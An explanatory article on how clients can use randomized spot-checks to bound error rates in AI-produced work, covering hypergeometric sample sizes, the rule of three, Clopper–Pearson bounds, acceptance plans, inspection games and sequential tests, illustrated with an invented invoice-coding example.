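# Randomized spot-checks of delegated AI work and what they guarantee

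## What is a spot-check of delegated AI work, and what is it for?

A spot-check, or audit, of delegated AI work is a re-check of items that a client picks at random from a large body of results. The client orders and pays for the work, and the vendor does it with AI and returns the results. An item is one returned result, such as a coded invoice, a translated page or a software change, and the N items that arrive together form a batch. A defect is an item that a perfect check would reject, and D is the number of defects in the batch. The client re-checks n of the N items and accepts the rest unseen, where n is the sample size and q = n/N is the audit rate.

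### The cost of producing and the cost of checking

The client sees only the results, not how they were produced. An invoice that a strong model read twice looks the same as one that a cheap model read once, if both have plausible account codes. To find out whether a code is right, someone, usually a trained person, has to redo at least part of the work.

AI has widened the gap between these two costs. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the cost of automating a task, which falls with computing power and accumulated knowledge, and the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and falls far more slowly, if at all. As a result, a growing amount of work is cheap for machines to do but too expensive for people to check. The first AI products to spread widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which users can judge in seconds, as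 the paper points out. For longer tasks with more at stake, Catalini and colleagues expect firms to find it in their own interest to use unverified output. The paper is theoretical and makes sweeping forecasts, but this part of its argument depends only on the two costs.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides how often to hand a task to an AI system and how much effort to spend verifying the output, weighing the reward for success against that effort. A worker who is poor at spotting AI errors may delegate everything and check little, even where this lowers the value of the work to the employer. A small difference in verification ability can move a worker from checked to unchecked delegation. This behavior arises in the model even though workers are neither lazy nor mistaken about the AI, so urging them to be careful would not remove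 it.

Some items will therefore go unchecked, and the reviewer has to decide how many and which. Financial auditors have long accepted that they won't check everything. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, the US body that oversees company auditors, justifies some uncertainty by weighing the cost and time of examining all the data against the harm that a wrong conclusion from a sample could do. If these factors don't justify the uncertainty, the only alternative is to examine everything, which the standard says is seldom necessary.

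### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a client sends 10,000 supplier invoices to an AI vendor, which charges $2 per invoice to assign each one to an account in the client's ledger. The vendor can work carefully or take a shortcut, such as using a cheaper model and skipping a second pass.

| | Careful work | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's cost per invoice | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| Share of defects | 1% | 6% |
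| Defects in the batch (D) | 100 | 600 |
| Vendor's profit on the batch, if all goes unnoticed | $10,000 | $16,000 |
| Client's loss, at $50 per ordinary defect | $5,000 | $30,000 |

The shortcut saves g = $0.60 per invoice, or $6,000 on the batch, and causes additional defects that cost the client $25,000. A re-check costs the client $15 per invoice, because a bookkeeper has to open the document and code it from scratch. The detection rate r, the chance that checking a defective item exposes the defect, is 0.9. An ordinary defect costs $50, but the batch may also contain a severe error, a single defect whose cost is large compared with the value of the whole batch. In this example, a severe error costs $500,000.

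Re-checking all 10,000 invoices would cost $150,000, which is seven and a half times the total fee of $20,000 and five times what ordinary defects cost the client even if the vendor takes the shortcut throughout. Checking fewer invoices would lower the total, but each re-check would still cost more than it is worth. A random re-check costs $15. In a shortcut batch it exposes a defect with probability 0.06 × 0.9 = 0.054, so at $50 a defect it is worth $2.70 on average, compared with 45 cents in a careful batch.

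Severe errors aside, no spot-check in this example saves enough by removing defects to cover its cost. Its value has to come from what the reviewer can infer about the unopened invoices, or from encouraging the vendor to work carefully instead of taking the shortcut because its work might be checked.

### Measuring the error rate and deterring shortcuts

When a client uses a spot-check to measure, the vendor has already delivered the batch, so D is fixed, though the client doesn't know it. All the chance comes from the client's random draw. The result can be stated as a detection guarantee, which says that if defects exceed a stated level, the spot-check will find at least one with a stated probability. The client compares that level with the tolerable error rate, the highest share of defects the client is willing to accept. The calculation requires a count of items, a detection rate and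 a random draw. It doesn't involve prices or motives, so it applies equally to dishonest and careless vendors.

Deterrence changes the problem because D now depends on the check. A vendor who expects a check can weigh the saving g against the audit rate, the detection rate and L, the vendor's total loss when the client finds a defect, including the fee and any penalty. Game theory provides the mathematics for this. *Recursive Inspection Games* (Von Stengel, 2014) describes an inspection game as one in which an inspector with limited resources verifies that another party keeps to obligations it has an incentive to break. The inspector would rather inspect if the other party violates, and save the inspection if it complies. The inspected party prefers to comply if an inspection is coming and to violate if none is. Whichever fixed plan one side chooses, the other side's best response gives the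 first a reason to change it, so in equilibrium both sides randomize. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, presents the general problem as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. The inspector still uses a statistical test, but the inspected party now decides, in its own interest, whether there is a violation to detect.

A spot-check can do one of these jobs well and the other badly. Suppose the client quietly re-checks 500 invoices after paying and has no right to a refund. The client gets a good estimate of the error rate, but the vendor has no reason to work differently next time. Now suppose the client writes into the contract a re-check of ten random invoices, with a heavy penalty for a single defect. This may keep the vendor careful if the penalty is heavy enough for how often the client checks. But it measures the error rate poorly,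 since a batch done entirely by shortcut will pass a check of ten invoices more often than not.

A client that measures a low error rate while the vendor expects checks cannot assume the rate will stay low once the checks stop.

### Why the choice must be random

Most people who review AI output without a plan look at whatever seems suspicious or important. *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a tianpan.co blog post for software teams, describes this habit among people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. It says reviewers look at large changes, familiar code and whatever arrives during working hours, and miss small configuration changes. It also objects that a team that reviews by feel never knows what fraction of the output it has inspected, and so would not notice if the defect rate doubled. The post offers little data on where the defects are,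 but this second objection does not depend on that.

The statistical reason for drawing items at random is that each item's chance of selection is known and is the same whether the item is sound or defective. Suppose a client instead opens 50 of the 10,000 invoices because they look odd, and finds 5 defects, a rate of 10%. The rate among the other 9,950 could be far lower if the client is good at spotting defects, or higher if the vendor's typical mistake looks normal. The client can't tell which, because nobody knows how likely a defective invoice was to catch the client's attention.

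The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2022), the sampling standard of Britain's audit regulator, defines statistical sampling as sampling that selects items at random and uses probability theory to evaluate the results. The standard accepts haphazard selection, in which an auditor picks items without any system while trying to avoid bias, only for non-statistical sampling. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, gave factory inspectors a method of selection that leaves no room for personal judgment. The inspector numbers one chip for each piece of product, mixes the chips in a bowl and draws as many as the sample needs. Today a random number generator does the job of the chips.

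Deterrence is another reason to choose the items at random. If the client always opens the invoices above $10,000 and never the small ones, a vendor who works this out can code the large ones carefully and take the shortcut on the rest. The client's checks would then find no problems even though most of the batch was poorly coded.

A client can still use judgment before drawing the random sample. The PCAOB expects an auditor to examine individually any item for which no sampling risk is acceptable, for example because an error in it could by itself exceed the tolerable amount. The auditor then samples only from the remaining items, and may first sort them into groups of similar items and sample each group. A client who distrusts handwritten invoices can likewise put them in a separate group and check more of them, as long as the client picks invoices at random within the group and projects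 each group's result only to that group.

### Sampling risk and non-sampling risk

An auditor can still draw the wrong conclusion from a random sample. The PCAOB defines sampling risk as the possibility that the auditor's conclusion from a sample differs from the one the same test would have produced if applied to every item. This risk comes from an unlucky draw and shrinks as the sample grows. Non-sampling risk covers every other way of reaching a wrong conclusion, and a larger sample does not reduce it. For example, the auditor may choose a procedure that cannot reveal the error in question, or may examine a faulty document and miss the fault.

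The two combine when a client checks ten invoices from a shortcut batch. If the check were perfect, the chance that all ten would pass would be 0.94 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 54%, entirely because of sampling risk. The actual check misses one defect in ten, which raises the chance of a clean result to about 57%. If the client checks 100 invoices instead, the figures fall to roughly 0.2% and 0.4%. Re-checking all 10,000 would eliminate sampling risk, but the client would still overlook 60 of the 600 defects on average.

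The re-check cannot catch some errors. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who asks customers to confirm the debts on a company's books, which cannot reveal debts missing from the books. Likewise, if the vendor drops 40 invoices without saying so, no sample of the returned items will show it. To find the omission, the client has to compare the returned batch with the list of invoices it sent.

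Both kinds of risk can lead to accepting a bad batch or rejecting a good one. Auditors worry most about accepting a bad batch, because that leaves a wrong opinion standing. According to the FRC, rejecting a good one usually leads to extra work that uncovers the mistake. A client with a penalty clause has more reason to worry about wrong rejection, since it means charging a vendor who did the work properly.

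### Where the tools come from

The methods come from four fields that developed largely separately. Factory sampling began in the Bell telephone system, where Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, used probability theory to protect the buyer of a producer's lots at the least inspection expense. The need to assure the quality of wartime material then led to a system of sampling plans that became a US military standard, as *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982) recounts. Financial auditors sample company records, and their standards add rules for choosing items and judging the errors found. Inspection games go back to arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line or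 seismic tremors under a test ban, when the other party may tamper with the population to avoid detection. The economics of law enforcement addresses how much checking is worth its cost. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds that of the alternatives, and asks what mix of enforcement spending and punishment minimizes the total loss to society. That mix generally leaves some offences undetected.

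Factory and audit sampling mostly serve measurement, while the other two fields deal with deterrence. But engineers at Bell had already seen that sampling for measurement could also deter poor quality. Under the Dodge and Romig tables of 1941, inspectors checked every item in a lot that failed its sample. The engineers reported that in practice this pushed producers to control quality during manufacture to avoid high inspection costs.

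### Spot-checks of AI output today

Practice among software teams seems to lag well behind the theory. A tianpan.co post cites a study of pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents wrote for popular open-source projects. In that study, 61% of the pull requests had no recorded review, and other agents did most of the reviewing that took place. The post considers "review 10% at random" a real improvement on reviewing by feel, but argues for full acceptance sampling. A team would group similar output into a batch, such as one week's routine software updates, set a sample size and an allowable number of defects in advance, and send the whole batch to human review if the sample had more defects than allowed. Because the sample is used to judge the process that produced the batch, repairing only the sampled failures would not be enough.

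Researchers have begun to work on both purposes. For measurement, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tests whether a model's stated confidence and the verdicts of other models can reduce the number of answers that people must check. It groups the answers to thousands of benchmark questions by confidence, simulates random audits within the groups 5,000 times at five budgets, and compares the estimates with the known accuracy. *IMMACULATE* (2026) assumes that the provider of a language model may be dishonest. An auditor selects a small random subset of requests and asks the provider to prove that it executed them honestly. Even if the test exposes only 1% of dishonest responses, auditing about 3,000 requests gives a 95% chance of catching a provider who cheats on 10% of requests, whether the service handles a million requests or billions.

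*More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) simulates random audits of the factual claims in a document and finds that a limited audit becomes less informative as the document grows. The result differs from *IMMACULATE*'s because the two papers make different assumptions about errors. *IMMACULATE* holds the share of bad items constant, so a larger service also contains more of them to find. *More Claims, Less Evidence* considers largely correct documents with a few hidden errors, which are harder to find among more claims. A sample of 100 invoices, for example, will almost certainly include at least one of the 600 defects in a shortcut batch, but it has only a one in a hundred chance of including a single $500,000 error. The simulation uses benchmark claims with known labels and a checker that never errs, so audits of real documents may be less informative.

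## How many outputs must be checked to bound the error rate?

The number of outputs to check depends mainly on the error rate the client can tolerate and the risk of an unlucky draw it accepts. The size of the batch matters much less. The calculations below assume a perfect check (r = 1); a check that misses defects needs a larger sample.

### The chance of missing every defect

Suppose a batch contains ten items, two of them defective, and the client draws three at random. The first item is sound with probability 8/10. If it is, seven of the remaining nine items are sound, so the second is sound with probability 7/9. If both are sound, the third is sound with probability 6/8. The product is 0.467, so the client would miss both defects almost half the time.

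The same steps work for any batch. With D defects among N items and a sample of n, the chance that the sample contains no defects is

(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1).

This is the zero-defect case of the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of defects in the sample when the client samples without replacement, never drawing the same item twice.

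If the sample is small compared with the batch, taking out a few items hardly changes the mix of those that remain. Every factor is then close to 1 − D/N, and the product is approximately

(1 − D/N)^n.

For the ten-item batch this gives 0.512, noticeably higher than the exact 0.467 because a sample of three is a large part of ten. For 50 invoices from the shortcut batch, which has 600 defects among 10,000, the approximation gives 4.53% and the exact formula 4.50%. The approximation is always slightly too high, because each sound item the client removes leaves a higher share of defects among the rest. A client who uses it may therefore check a few more items than necessary, but never too few.

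### Sample sizes when no defects turn up

To choose n, the client decides how large a chance of a miss it will accept, commonly 5%. If p is the tolerable error rate, the sample must satisfy (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which means

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

At a tolerable rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the client needs 59 checks. The table also gives the exact hypergeometric figures for the batch of 10,000 invoices.

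| Tolerable error rate | Checks needed, very large batch | Checks needed, 10,000 invoices | Cost at $15 per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 59 | $885 |
| 1% | 299 | 294 | $4,410 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,588 | $38,820 |

A client who checks 59 random invoices and finds no defects can guarantee that, if 5% or more of the batch were defective, the sample would have had at least a 95% chance of including a defective invoice. Lowering the tolerable defect rate tenfold requires roughly ten times as many checks. Checking enough invoices for the same guarantee at 0.1% would cost the client almost twice the vendor's fee.

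Auditors have long used the same arithmetic. *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American accountants' professional body, the AICPA, lists 149 checks for a tolerable rate of 2% and 29 for 10%, both at 5% risk. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed six large firms about their tests of company controls, such as whether someone approved each payment. The firms typically plan to find no deviations, and their settings give samples of 22 items (10% tolerable rate, 90% confidence) to 59 items (5% tolerable rate, 95% confidence).

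### The rule of three

A client who has checked n items and found no defects can reverse the calculation to find how high the error rate could still be. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Taking logarithms of the same equation gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

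After 300 clean checks, the rule gives a bound of 1%, and the exact bound is 0.99%. After ten, the rule gives 30%, and the exact bound is 25.9%. The rule is safe to use because it overestimates the bound, but it is crude for very small samples. The client replaces the 3 with 2.3 for 90% confidence or 4.6 for 99%.

The rule is common in medicine. If a side effect never appears in a drug trial with n patients, the upper limit for its frequency is 3/n, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The paper traces the first discussion of the rule in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30, and advises reviewers to check how thoroughly a trial's investigators looked for side effects before relying on a count of zero.

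### Why the percentage checked hardly matters

Checking 5% of every batch protects large batches much better than small ones. If 5 items in a batch of 100 are defective, a 5% audit covers five items and misses every defect 77% of the time. In a batch of 100,000 with the same error rate, a 5% audit covers 5,000 items and is practically certain to find defects. Even if only 0.1% of that batch were defective, the audit would miss all 100 defects only 0.6% of the time.

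To get the 95% guarantee at a tolerable rate of 5%, the client must check 45 items in the batch of 100 and 59 in the batch of 100,000. The AICPA's sample sizes also level off as the population grows. For a plan that allows for a few deviations, the sample is 45 items for a population of 50, 87 for 500, and 93 for both 5,000 and 100,000. The PCAOB likewise advises auditors that population size has virtually no effect on sample size unless the population is very small.

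A random sample's precision depends mostly on how many items it contains. *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (2026), which concerns manual checks of matched database records, gives the usual correction for batch size. If n items are checked from a batch of N and the true error rate is p, the variance of the estimated rate is p(1 − p)/n multiplied by the correction factor (N − n)/(N − 1). For a 5% audit, that factor is about 0.95, which narrows the margin of error by only 2.5%, whether the batch has a thousand items or a million.

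Batch size does matter if the client wants to limit the number of defects instead of their share. To rule out ten or more defects, the client has to check 2,588 items in a batch of 10,000 but almost 26,000 in a batch of 100,000. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that no cleverer audit can avoid this growth. They study automated filters that choose which documents people will review, and sample the discarded documents to bound how many relevant ones the filter lost. Any valid audit that can reliably rule out m lost documents among N discarded ones requires opening on the order of N/m of them, even if earlier results guide which to open next. A simple random sample matches this minimum up to a constant factor.

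### When the sample contains defects

Finding one or two defects does not make the sample useless, but it raises the upper bound. The standard method is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. If the client finds k defects in n checks, it computes the chance of finding k or fewer at a supposed error rate p:

Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i), for i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. It then raises p until that chance falls to 5%. With two defects in 300 checks, the observed rate is 0.67%. If the true rate were 1%, two or fewer defects would turn up in about 42% of samples, so 1% is quite compatible with the result. At 2.1% the figure is down to 5%, and this is the upper bound.

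Auditors usually look the answer up. McGraw Hill reprints the AICPA's evaluation tables, which assume a large population. These are some of the upper bounds at 5% risk:

| Items checked | No defects found | 1 defect | 2 defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

One defect in 500 checks supports the same bound as none in 300. If the client accepts a 10% risk that the bound is too low, the bounds for zero, one and two defects in 300 checks fall to 0.8%, 1.3% and 1.8%. For a small batch, the client can use hypergeometric probabilities in the same procedure to bound the number of defects, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari do.

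Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the client finds no defects, the estimated standard error is zero, so the formula gives an error rate of exactly 0% with no margin, however few outputs were checked. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, advise against this formula for checking labelled training data, where errors should be rare, and recommend the exact method.

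Planning a sample around a margin of error can also mislead. *MedHal* (2025), a dataset of about 800,000 items for detecting false medical statements by AI, uses the formula n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/E². With the most cautious assumption, p = 0.5, and a margin E of 5 percentage points, the formula gives 385 checks. That margin is enough to judge whether a dataset is mostly correct, but it is too wide for the invoices, where careful and shortcut work differ by just 5 points. Estimating a rate near 1% to within half a point would take about 1,520 checks, or 1,320 after the correction for a batch of 10,000.

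### What AS 2315 requires

The PCAOB's sampling standard sets no minimum sample size. For a test of controls, it requires the auditor to consider the tolerable deviation rate, the likely deviation rate, and the acceptable risk of relying too much on the control. It suggests a risk of 5% to 10% for auditors who prefer to quantify it, and gives 5% or less as a reasonable tolerable rate if the auditor plans to rely heavily on the test.

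The standard's example uses a tolerable rate of 5%. If the auditor finds no deviations in 60 items, the risk that the true rate is above 5% may be acceptably low. If the auditor finds two or more, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high. The example doesn't cover a single deviation, but in the AICPA tables the upper bound on the true rate is then 7.7% at 5% risk and 6.4% at 10% risk. Both bounds exceed 5%, so even one deviation is too many in a sample of 60.

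Two other rules carry over well to AI work. If the auditor cannot examine a selected item by the planned procedure or an alternative, the item ordinarily counts as a deviation. So a client who draws an invoice and can't find the original should count it as a defect rather than draw a replacement. The auditor must also consider the nature and cause of each deviation, because an intentional irregularity calls for a broader response than a mistake.

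The PCAOB's amendment to AS 2315, effective December 15, 2026, changes only paragraph .11, on non-sampling risk, and leaves the rules on sample size and evaluation as they are. It may do little more than update a reference, since paragraph .11 refers to AS 1110, which the PCAOB will rescind on the same day, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB postpones QC 1000 effective date*.

### Acceptance plans and the risks to both parties

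With an upper bound, the client knows how bad a batch might be but still has to decide whether to accept it. Under an acceptance plan, the client commits in advance to checking n items and accepting the batch if at most c of them fail. The 59-check sample is a plan with c = 0.

Every plan has some chance of accepting a bad batch, which the quality-control literature calls the consumer's risk, and some chance of rejecting a good one, called the producer's risk. The plan's operating curve shows both, because it gives the chance of acceptance at every possible error rate. That chance is the Clopper–Pearson sum again, with c in place of k.

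Demanding no failures is hard on the vendor. Suppose the client checks 300 items and rejects the batch if even one fails. This protects the client against error rates above 1%, but a vendor with a rate of 0.5%, half the tolerable level, passes only 22% of the time (0.995^300 ≈ 0.22). To pass 95% of the time, the vendor would need an error rate of about 0.017%, or roughly one defect in 5,900 items.

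A client that allows a few failures in the sample can better protect both itself and the vendor. Klie and colleagues describe a standard search for the smallest plan that does this. The client chooses an error rate to accept, an error rate to reject, and a maximum risk for each party. Starting with c = 0 allowed failures, it finds the largest sample that still protects the vendor and the smallest that protects the client. If the second is larger than the first, it raises c by one and tries again.

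In the invoice example, the client wants to accept careful work (1% defects) and reject shortcut work (6%), with a 5% risk of error on each side. If the client allows no failures (c = 0), it needs at least 49 checks to keep its own risk within 5%, but the vendor's risk exceeds 5% after only 5 checks. The smallest c that meets both limits is 3, where the client needs at least 127 checks and the vendor's limit is 137. The client therefore checks 127 invoices, at a cost of $1,905, and accepts the batch if no more than three fail. The table compares the chance of acceptance under this plan and two zero-failure plans.

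| True error rate | 59 checks, no failures | 127 checks, up to 3 failures | 300 checks, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | over 99% | 22% |
| 1% (careful work) | 55% | 96% | 5% |
| 3% | 17% | 47% | under 0.1% |
| 6% (shortcut) | 3% | 5% | under 0.1% |

The 59-check plan stops shortcut work, but it would also reject almost half of careful batches. If a rejection triggers a penalty, no careful vendor would want to sign the contract. At a 3% error rate, the 127-check plan is about equally likely to accept or reject a batch. Klie and colleagues call the range between the two named rates the indifference zone. A client who cares about the difference between 1% and 3% must lower the upper rate and pay for more checks.

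The number of checks needed rises quickly as the two rates get closer. To accept a very large batch with a 0.5% error rate and reject one with a 1% rate, at the same risks as before, the client would need about 3,100 checks and allow up to 22 failures. The AICPA's guidance for auditors similarly calls for larger samples when some deviations are expected. At a tolerable deviation rate of 5%, the sample grows from 59 items if the auditor expects no deviations to 93 if the expected rate is 1%, 181 at 2% and 361 at 3%.

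### Sampling plans for annotated data

The closest tested precedent for delegated AI work is data annotation, in which workers label thousands of texts or images that developers use for training. Klie and colleagues found that most annotation projects choose their sample sizes without justification, and the samples are often too small. If the true error rate is 5%, for example, checking 100 labels estimates it to within about 4 percentage points.

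One study tested acceptance plans on two datasets whose errors earlier researchers had counted. CoNLL 2003, a collection of news sentences with names marked, has errors in 6.4% of its 3,380 sentences. IMDB, a set of nearly 25,000 film reviews labelled as positive or negative, has a 2.0% error rate. In 1,000 simulated draws, a strict plan designed to accept datasets with a 1% error rate and reject those with a 3% rate rejected CoNLL almost every time. IMDB's error rate falls between those two rates, in the plan's indifference zone, and its results were inconclusive.

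The strict acceptance plan needed 585 checks for CoNLL. Estimating the error rate to within one percentage point would have taken 803 or 1,389, depending on the rate assumed beforehand. Klie and colleagues say acceptance plans can reduce the number of checks by up to 50%, but the largest reductions come from plans that stop early. With a fixed sample size, an acceptance plan can need more checks than an estimate. Under their more relaxed settings, IMDB needed 305 checks for the acceptance plan and as few as 260 for the estimate. An acceptance plan also gives the client less information, because it is designed to decide whether to accept the work, not to measure the error rate precisely.

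Klie and colleagues assume that errors occur independently, and name this as a limitation. The assumption is stronger than necessary for a simple random draw from a finished batch. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, in their version for a finite collection, treat every item and its correct label as fixed, so only the draw is random. The calculation therefore still holds if a vendor miscodes every invoice from one supplier. Clustering does matter if the client draws whole groups, such as all the invoices in a folder, and counts each invoice as a separate check. Klie and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling whole sentences, because the labels within a sentence often depend on each other.

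An accept-or-reject plan also depends on defects being a matter of fact. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) studies people who choose the better of two AI answers while an expert checks a sample of each person's choices. The test based on these checks made more errors on a dataset where preferences were close to an even split. When reasonable people disagree about which answer is better, an expert's disagreement is weak evidence of careless work. A client who delegates summaries or marketing copy faces this problem far more than one who delegates account codes.

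*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) proposes certifying AI systems with small samples. The system answers each of 50 to 100 random questions several times, and a person marks its most frequent answer to each question right or wrong. The system's "reliability level" is the number of right answers divided by one more than the number of questions checked. Fifty right answers out of fifty give a level of 98%, whereas the AICPA table supports only 94.1% for the same result. Averaged over many samples, Mouzouni's level is slightly below the true share of right answers, but the level from a single sample can easily be too high. For a system that is right 95% of the time, 50 checks would give a level above 95% in about 28% of samples. The Clopper–Pearson bound is therefore better for a client with one batch and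 one sample.

### How to read a 95% guarantee

The 95% describes how the sampling procedure performs over many random draws, not the probability that this batch is good. The two are easy to confuse. Klie and colleagues, for example, mistakenly write that an accepted batch has an error rate below the acceptable level "with a chance of β", but in their notation β is the consumer's risk, the chance of accepting a batch whose error rate is at the unacceptable level.

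To find the probability that a particular batch is good, the client would also need to know how common bad batches are. Suppose the tolerable error rate is 5% and all 59 sampled invoices are clean. A sample this size comes back clean for 55% of careful batches and 2.6% of shortcut batches. If one vendor in ten takes the shortcut, the chance that this batch is a shortcut batch is about 0.5%. If nine in ten do, the chance is 30%, even though the sample and the 95% guarantee are the same.

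A batch can contain defects even when the sample has none. More than half of careful batches pass the 59-check test, though each contains 100 defects. If only one of the 10,000 invoices were defective, a client who re-checked 9,900 of them would still have a 1% chance of missing it.

The guarantee covers only the items that had a chance of selection. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no number of labels from inside a filter's selected set can give a useful bound on what the filter missed outside it. Likewise, a client who checks only the invoices that look suspicious cannot usefully bound the errors in the rest.

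The client must also choose the sampling rule before seeing the results. Suppose it checks 59 invoices, finds two defects and sends the batch back for repair. It then needs a new random sample to get a guarantee for the repaired batch. It cannot reuse the same 59 invoices, because the vendor now knows which ones were checked.

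## Can checking stop early or continue from batch to batch?

A fixed-sample guarantee holds only if the client decides, before seeing any results, how many items to check. But a client would like to stop as soon as the answer looks clear, and it usually buys more than one batch from the same vendor. This section again assumes a perfect check.

### Why stopping at a good moment breaks the guarantee

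Suppose a client wants to show that fewer than 5% of the items in a very large batch are defective. If the client fixes the sample size in advance, any of these results is enough: no defects in 59 checks, one in 93, two in 124, three in 153 or four in 181. If the true rate is exactly 5%, each plan has at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing the batch.

Suppose the client counts the defects found so far after every check and stops at whichever of the five results it reaches first. It has a 4.8% chance of stopping after 59 checks. There is another 2.6% chance that it finds a defect in the first 59 checks but has only one after 93. The other three stopping points add 1.8%, 1.4% and 1.1%. The total is 11.7%, more than twice the risk the client thinks it is taking, and it keeps growing if the client continues past 181 checks.

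Statisticians call it peeking when an experimenter tests repeatedly as data come in and stops the first time the result looks significant. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, simulates peeking when there is no real effect. With up to 10,000 observations, the false-positive rate is more than double the stated rate. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that with no limit on the sample size, a false positive is practically certain under most common tests.

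Stopping early is harmless if the remaining checks could not change the decision. Under the plan that checks 127 invoices and allows three failures, the client can stop at the fourth failure. In a shortcut batch this happens after about 66 checks on average. The client should not use the shortened sample to estimate the error rate, because a sample that stops at a failure tends to overstate it.

### Planning to look twice

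A client can also look at the results early if it accounts for this when calculating the risks. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, compares two plans for a batch of 1,000 items. Under the first, the client checks 134 items and accepts the batch if at most three fail. Under the second, the client checks 88 items, accepts the batch if at most one fails, and rejects it if four or more fail. If two or three fail, the client checks another 88 and accepts the batch if at most four items fail across both samples.

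The chance of accepting a batch with 5% defects is 7.8% under both plans, and the two-stage plan rejects fewer batches with 1% defects. The two-stage plan checks 88 items, then another 88 if a second sample is needed, which averages about 106 checks for a batch with 1% defects. According to the chapter, such plans work badly when each test takes days, as it does when testing food for bacteria.

### Wald's sequential test

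The statistician Abraham Wald extended this idea in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). His sequential probability ratio test compares two error rates chosen in advance and lets the inspector decide after every item. The RAC, a reliability center of the US Defense Department, sets out the steps for pass/fail items.

In the invoice example, the two defect rates are again 1% and 6%, with a 5% risk each of rejecting careful work (α) and accepting shortcut work (β). After each check, the client calculates how many times more likely the results so far are at 6% than at 1%. This ratio starts at 1. Each defect multiplies it by 6, because a defect is six times more likely at the 6% rate. Each sound invoice multiplies it by 0.94/0.99, or about 0.95.

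The client rejects the batch once the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α = 19 and accepts it once the ratio falls to β/(1 − α) = 1/19, or about 0.053. Between those thresholds, it checks another invoice. A short run might go like this:

| Checks | Result | Ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | all sound | 0.63 |
| 10 | defect | 3.76 |
| 11–30 | all sound | 1.33 |
| 31 | defect | 8.01 |
| 32–43 | all sound | 4.30 |
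| 44 | defect | 25.8: reject |

A reviewer can avoid the multiplication by using formulas from Accendo Reliability, an engineering website, which turn the thresholds into two parallel lines. With the invoice figures, the client accepts after n checks if they have found at most 0.0281n − 1.60 defects, and rejects if they have found at least 0.0281n + 1.60. The client therefore accepts after 57 checks if none finds a defect. If exactly one defect turns up along the way, the client accepts at check 93 instead. If two turn up in the first 14 checks, the client rejects the work.

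On average, the test needs about 83 checks for a careful batch and 56 for a shortcut batch, compared with 127 under the fixed plan. It wrongly rejects about 3% of careful batches and accepts about 5% of shortcut batches. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same two risks needs fewer checks on average for either kind of batch. About 18% of careful batches still need more than 127 checks, so a client with a fixed budget would have to set a maximum and recalculate the risks.

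BSI's *sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, a British edition of an international standard, assumes that defects occur independently. It allows the plans to be used on an isolated batch if the batch is large and its expected defect rate is well below 10%. The invoice batch meets both conditions if the client draws the invoices at random. Like the fixed plan, the test has an indifference zone between its two rates, so accepting a batch would not show that its defect rate is near 1%.

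### Intervals that hold at every stopping time

Wald's test requires the client to follow a stopping rule it chose in advance. Newer methods, called anytime-valid, let the client stop whenever it likes, even for unforeseen reasons, such as a bookkeeper falling ill.

These methods treat checking as betting. Suppose the client starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that at least 5% of the invoices are defective. Each sound invoice multiplies the client's money by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each defect multiplies it by 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. If the defect rate is exactly 5%, the client breaks even on average, because 0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1. If the rate is higher, the client loses on average.

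By Ville's inequality, a player who starts a fair or losing game with $1 and can never go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The client can therefore review the results after every check and declare the defect rate below 5% once it has $20, with no more than a 5% risk of a false declaration. However, it needs 73 clean checks instead of 59, or 113 checks instead of 93 if one of the checked invoices is defective.

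To get an interval for the error rate, the client runs a bet of this kind against every possible rate at once. After each check, the interval consists of the rates against which the client has not yet won $20. The successive intervals form a confidence sequence. There is a 95% chance that every interval in a 95% confidence sequence contains the true rate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval provides that chance only at one sample size fixed in advance.

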